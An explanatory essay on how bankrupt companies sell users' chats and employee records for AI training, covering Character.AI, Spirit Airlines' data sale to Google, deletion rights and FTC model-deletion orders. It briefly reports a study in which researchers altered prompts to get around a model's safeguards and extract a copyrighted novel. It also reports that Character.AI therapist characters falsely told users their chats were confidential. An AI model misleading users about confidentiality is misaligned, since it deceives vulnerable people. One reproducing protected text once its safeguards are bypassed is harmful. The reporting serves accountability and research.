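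If Nora lives in California, she has a good case. The state's privacy act gives her a right to deletion that applies to whichever company holds her messages in January, so the sale order doesn't cancel it. Smirks and Pangs could argue that it is too new or too small for the act to cover. One of the act's tests is whether a company buys the data of 100,000 or more residents, and the buyer might reply that a transfer in a bankruptcy isn't a sale under the act, so it didn't buy the data. That argument seems weak, because the company would have just paid $24.7 million for a business with more than 21 million US accounts. But if the buyer refused to delete her messages, Nora couldn't sue and would have to complain to the state.

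If Nora lives in a state without a privacy statute, the result depends on Character.AI's old policy. On Finnegan's reading, the buyer must delete her chats if Character.AI had promised to, but under the contract's terms the promise stayed with the bankrupt company and the buyer can refuse. The FTC might intervene, particularly if many people had the same complaint, but Nora can't force it to.

She would have little to gain from suing on her own. According to ConductAtlas' *Perpetual Irrevocable Content License*, Character.AI's terms of service cap its liability at $100 or whatever the user paid, and require arbitration unless the user opts out by email within 30 days. A parent testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Character.AI had insisted on arbitration and the $100 cap under a contract that the parent's son had supposedly accepted at 15. The parent said that when the family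 began the arbitration, the company refused to take part.

The same terms give Character.AI a permanent licence to use everything people write on the platform, including their conversations. Smirks and Pangs might claim that it bought this licence and can keep using Nora's messages. In California, she would still have a statutory right to have them deleted. Elsewhere, she could argue that the buyer can't keep the licence without also keeping the promises in the privacy policy, because a buyer that takes over an ongoing contract in bankruptcy must normally accept its burdens along with its benefits. That argument depends on the privacy policy being part of the user agreement, and American courts have disagreed about whether it is.

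A resale would make the chats harder to delete. If Smirks and Pangs had given a copy to a related company in mid-January, deleting Nora's account would leave that copy intact. California's act requires a business to pass deletion requests on to the companies it has sold the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In a state without such a rule, Nora would have to find out who had her messages, and the signed contract doesn't require anyone to tell her.

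Shannon could remove most of these differences by ordering the buyer to delete any user's chats on request, wherever the user lives, and to pass the request to anyone who has received a copy. The buyer of 23andMe agreed to let customers delete their data permanently. Under the November contract, Smirks and Pangs would also have to agree to the order or give up its right to withdraw from the deal.

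## Customer records and AI models sold for training

Toysmart's bidders wanted its customer list to sell to the people on it. An AI developer may want old messages to teach a model how people write, argue and get work done. The developer doesn't need to contact the people who wrote them or even know their names. The usual conditions on a sale of customer data, such as requiring a buyer in the same line of business, were not designed for this use.

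### Google's purchase from Spirit Airlines

Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, filed for bankruptcy in August 2025 and stopped flying on 2 May 2026. On 14 August, Google won an auction for the airline's internal data with a $10 million bid. Google planned to use the data to improve its products and AI models, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026).

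The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* reports that the records listed in the contract include 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, 3.4 million payroll records and 148,018 employee tax forms. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) cites a November court filing that put the number of emails at about 1.9 billion, but other reports that month still used the lower figure.

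Spirit excluded its customers' records from the sale, including 30.9 million call recordings and 15.8 million customer chat sessions. But the contract let Spirit sell its customer list to travel and hospitality companies. CX Today's *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question* quotes a filing in which Spirit's investment banker said the airline was already marketing the list.

#### What Google promised about names

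Under the August contract, an outside firm had to de-identify the data before Google received it, by removing or altering anything that could link a record to a person. The firm had to certify that its work met the standard in California's privacy act or, for health material, the federal health privacy rules, even where those laws would not otherwise apply.

But Google could choose this firm, had to pay it, and could comment on its methods. The Next Web accepted that these terms are normal in a commercial contract, though they fall short of an independent audit.

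The firm also had to preserve "referential integrity", so that records about the same person stay linked. If a flight attendant becomes Employee 4471 in the payroll system, she is also Employee 4471 in her emails and chats. The links make the archive useful because a developer can follow a problem from the first complaint to the repair. But anyone who recognises her in one message can also read the rest. In a companion app's log, the same method would keep Dana's message about her job and town linked to her message about medication and dying.

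Google's main rival in the auction was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. Mercor bid $5.2 million for the de-identified data, then offered $7 million if it could take the raw data and anonymise it itself. The second offer was about a third higher, so a bankrupt company may raise less money for its creditors if it de-identifies data before selling it.

#### The workers' objections

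In August, the Association of Flight Attendants objected that the privacy terms did not adequately cover sensitive information (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). The union's lawyer, Charles Rubio, argued that the California standard "was built for customers" and that nobody had screened the employment records in a comparable way, according to Gizmodo. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) pointed out in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that the sale agreement covered consumers' privacy but never mentioned employees'. Both are lawyers at EPIC, which filed a brief supporting the union.

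The Bankruptcy Code has a similar gap, because its definition of personally identifiable information covers details that people give as consumers, but not those on an employee's payroll form. The consumer privacy ombudsman reported in October that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. She recommended the sale, but her review did not assess the risks to employees or third parties, as EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026) noted. Users of a companion app are consumers, so an ombudsman would consider them, but might still leave out someone like Chris, who appears only in Dana's messages.

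In October, 121 members of Congress wrote to both companies. They argued that AI systems can connect scattered details and identify people even after their names have been removed (Office of Rep. Hoyle, 2026). They wanted payroll and training records excluded and a ban on using the data to profile groups of workers. Google replied that it was "not looking to buy any personal information" (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*).

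#### The November terms and the ruling

Google then made concessions, and the union withdrew its objection on 9 November. Google agreed to leave out employees' health data, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). An independent assessor, chosen in consultation with the unions, would check the de-identified data. Google also had to keep the data confidential, process it in a secure environment and not try to re-identify anyone (Shepardson, 2026, *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*).

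Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November and found that the de-identification procedures complied with data protection law. A day later, according to EconoTimes, the court had not entered the written order, and nobody had confirmed that Google had the data. The union had made its withdrawal conditional on the order matching the terms it had negotiated.

The exclusions work best for records that Spirit kept in separate systems, such as drug tests. If a pilot told a colleague about his cancer in a Teams message, his privacy depends on the outside firm's software detecting it. Chat logs consist almost entirely of messages like that one. The workers also had a union with lawyers, and most chatbot users don't have one. In the Character.AI case, the state attorneys general have taken on that role.

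### Sales by closed startups

Smaller companies have been selling similar records with much less scrutiny. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, began selling their data in April 2026 and had handled more than 150 deals by October, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder, Keelan Miskell, received roughly $25,000 for his crypto startup's code and expected about $15,000 more for its workspace data, including Slack messages.

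Buyers also approach companies that haven't failed. In June, the startup Warmly announced that the software company HubSpot was acquiring it. Eight days later, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's Slack messages, files and meeting transcripts, but Warmly's founder refused, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 科创板日报. WIRED saw other pitches offering between $350,000 and $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026).

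These prices are still guesses. According to the MIT Technology Review report, no company has published a test comparing training on real workplace records with the alternatives.

None of these reports describes a sale of companion chats. The buyers mostly want examples of people doing office work. Companion chats would teach an AI agent little about that, and much of their text was written by another AI model. A developer of rival companions would probably value the logs more, because they show which replies kept people talking. A chatbot company's Slack archives can also contain users' secrets, if staff pasted conversations into them while fixing a fault. A startup that promised to delete its chat database could overlook those copies and sell them.

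### How training uses a log

Suppose Harbour, the invented companion app, gives Dana's conversations to a developer that trains a language model on them. The process has four main steps:

1. The developer turns the logs into plain text and may remove names or duplicate passages.
2. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it.
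3. The software compares each prediction with what Dana actually wrote and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output.
4. The developer saves the parameters in a file, which it can copy, license or sell without the logs.

That file contains no folder of Dana's messages, but a model can memorise some passages during training, especially ones that occur many times, and reproduce them when someone supplies the opening words.

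In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models a short passage from a book, asked them to continue it word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost exactly, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers tried altered versions of the request to get around its safeguards. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4% before refusing to continue.

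A bestseller is the easiest kind of text for a model to reproduce, since the internet is full of copies and quotations. Dana wrote her message about Chris once, so a model is much less likely to repeat it. A stranger also wouldn't know which opening words to try, though her husband might. A model is more likely to repeat details she mentioned every week for a year, such as a name or a diagnosis, than a single confession. The experiment is better evidence that models can store long texts than that they will reveal a particular person's chats.

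#### Why deletion comes too late

If Harbour later deletes Dana's log, the developer's model doesn't change, because its parameters are in a separate file. The developer can block certain answers, but that only hides the text. It can also try "unlearning", further training intended to remove specific information from the model, but it is hard to prove that this has worked. The surest method is to train a new model without her log, which can be very expensive.

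Retraining a model after removing some people's details from its training data could lead it to memorise other people's details, as Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025).

Surge AI, another data company, buys companies' archives to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise tasks. These simulations may contain the original records, so a readable copy could remain in use even after the source archive is deleted.

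A right to deletion protects users best before training begins. If Smirks and Pangs, the winning bidder for Character.AI, trains a new model on old chats in January and a user asks for deletion in February, the company may erase her log while the model keeps what it learned from that log.

### Where Character.AI's models came from

Character.AI's models may already have this problem, because the company itself has been training them on users' conversations. In its training disclosure, which Jones cites, the company acknowledged using people's interactions with the app and said the data could contain personal information. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company trained on minors' emotional disclosures, hid the practice, and failed to get parental consent for children under 13.

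Smirks and Pangs, the app's buyer, also gets the models. The company has promised to exclude minors' accounts from the sale, but has not promised to exclude models trained on their chats. The attorneys general had asked Judge Shannon on 20 November to exclude both the sensitive data and the models built from it. Under the public terms, a 15-year-old's messages could be left out of the database but still influence the models sold with it.

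On 12 November, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America wrote in a four-page letter to Shannon that users' chats are built into the company's models and that "there is precedent for demanding algorithmic disgorgement", another name for model deletion. Rijo reported that the letter was not a formal objection and did not ask Shannon for any particular order.

Winters enclosed a January 2026 test in which Character.AI's five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters all told the researcher that the conversation was confidential. The sample is small, but it is stronger evidence of a pattern than the individual replies that the states and the US Trustee quoted. The finding is also relevant to the models, because a user who believed that promise was unlikely to expect the company to train on her answers.

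#### Whether to wait

Jones wants the sale paused until someone has examined the company's records of where its training data came from. One open question he lists is whether the company trained on the chats of Sewell Setzer III, the Florida teenager whose family sued it.

The company can answer that it can't afford a long pause, since in three months its reported losses would use up about as much cash as Smirks and Pangs is paying. Older models also lose value as competitors release better ones. Kentucky's allegations are unproven, so Shannon would be delaying a sale meant to benefit creditors over conduct that no court has found unlawful.

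A short review seems more reasonable than an open-ended pause or no pause. If the company can trace each model's training data as well as it told the buyer it could, it could give those records to the ombudsman, who is already reviewing its AI assets. She might not be able to settle whether the training was lawful, but she could tell Shannon which models used children's chats. A buyer could run the app on another developer's model without acquiring the disputed ones, though the characters might then behave differently.

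### The orders to destroy models

Winters and the attorneys general had in mind FTC orders that required companies to delete models. These orders rest on the idea that a company shouldn't keep a product it made from data it had no right to use. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that an algorithm still reflects the data it learned from, so undoing the violation requires removing both the data and the algorithm.

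| Company and year | Data | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook users' data | Algorithms or equations that came from it, even partly |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos and videos in a storage app | Models built with them, within 90 days |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Data from children under 13 in a weight-loss programme | The children's data and any models built with it |
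| Rite Aid, 2023 | Images from facial recognition in its shops | The images and any algorithms developed from them |

Everalbum offered to store people's photos, then used them to develop facial recognition. According to Mintz (2024), the order against the company covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the data. Under that wording, a company can't keep a model by showing that most of its training data was lawful. A similar order against Character.AI could cover a model trained on billions of messages, even if only a few thousand came from accounts whose messages the company could not lawfully use.

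The order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, is the closest match because it concerned children under 13 and the federal children's privacy act. If Kentucky's allegations are true, the FTC could ask for the same remedy here. That remedy would protect children but might also shut down characters that millions of adults use, at least until the company replaced its models. A court might prefer to order the company to retrain its models by a deadline.

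The FTC now appears less willing to seek the deletion of data and algorithms. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called such deletion "more extreme measures", though he added that all options were on the table, Law360 reported. The FTC has also withdrawn its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing company. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* describes this as a shift in the agency's approach to AI. The Rytr case was not about training data, so it is better evidence of the agency's attitude than of its position on model deletion.

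These precedents also have limited legal weight. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid settled, and Cambridge Analytica, which was already bankrupt, did not contest its case. No court had to decide whether the FTC could order a model destroyed over its owner's objection.

### After the model has been sold

An order is easiest to enforce while the company that trained the model still has it. Bankruptcy doesn't prevent such an order. Rite Aid was in Chapter 11 when it agreed to its order, which needed the bankruptcy court's approval. But as of early December 2026, Character.AI was apparently under no such order that a buyer could inherit. If the sale closes at the end of the month, a regulator would need a case against Smirks and Pangs itself.

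A free-and-clear order would probably protect the buyer from a fine for unlawful training before the sale. It would protect the buyer less if the model later repeated a child's messages to another user, because the buyer would then be disclosing them. The hardest case is a model that never repeats anything private but works better because it was trained on chats the company had no right to use. A regulator could argue that continuing to profit from such a model is itself unfair, but the four orders in the table don't establish that this applies to an innocent buyer.

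European regulators can act more directly. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board advised that authorities could order a company to delete a model developed through unlawful use of personal data. The Board also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to appropriately assess whether the developer broke the law. Smirks and Pangs could therefore have trouble in Europe if it never looked at the training records.

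Copies make deletion hard to enforce everywhere. Google has had a licence to Character.AI's technology since 2024, and Disney is buying a licence too, but it isn't public whether either one includes models trained on users' chats. The new owner could also train a second model on the old one's answers. An order that covers products developed "in part" from the data might include the second model, but a regulator would first have to discover how it was trained. The Rite Aid order required the company to tell third parties to delete their copies, which is weaker than binding those third parties directly.

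Shannon could prevent much of this difficulty by requiring the buyer to keep the training records and accept any later deletion order as if it had trained the models itself. Smirks and Pangs would probably resist, because buyers would pay less for a model that a regulator might order destroyed. But if that risk is real, the lower price would accurately reflect the model's value.
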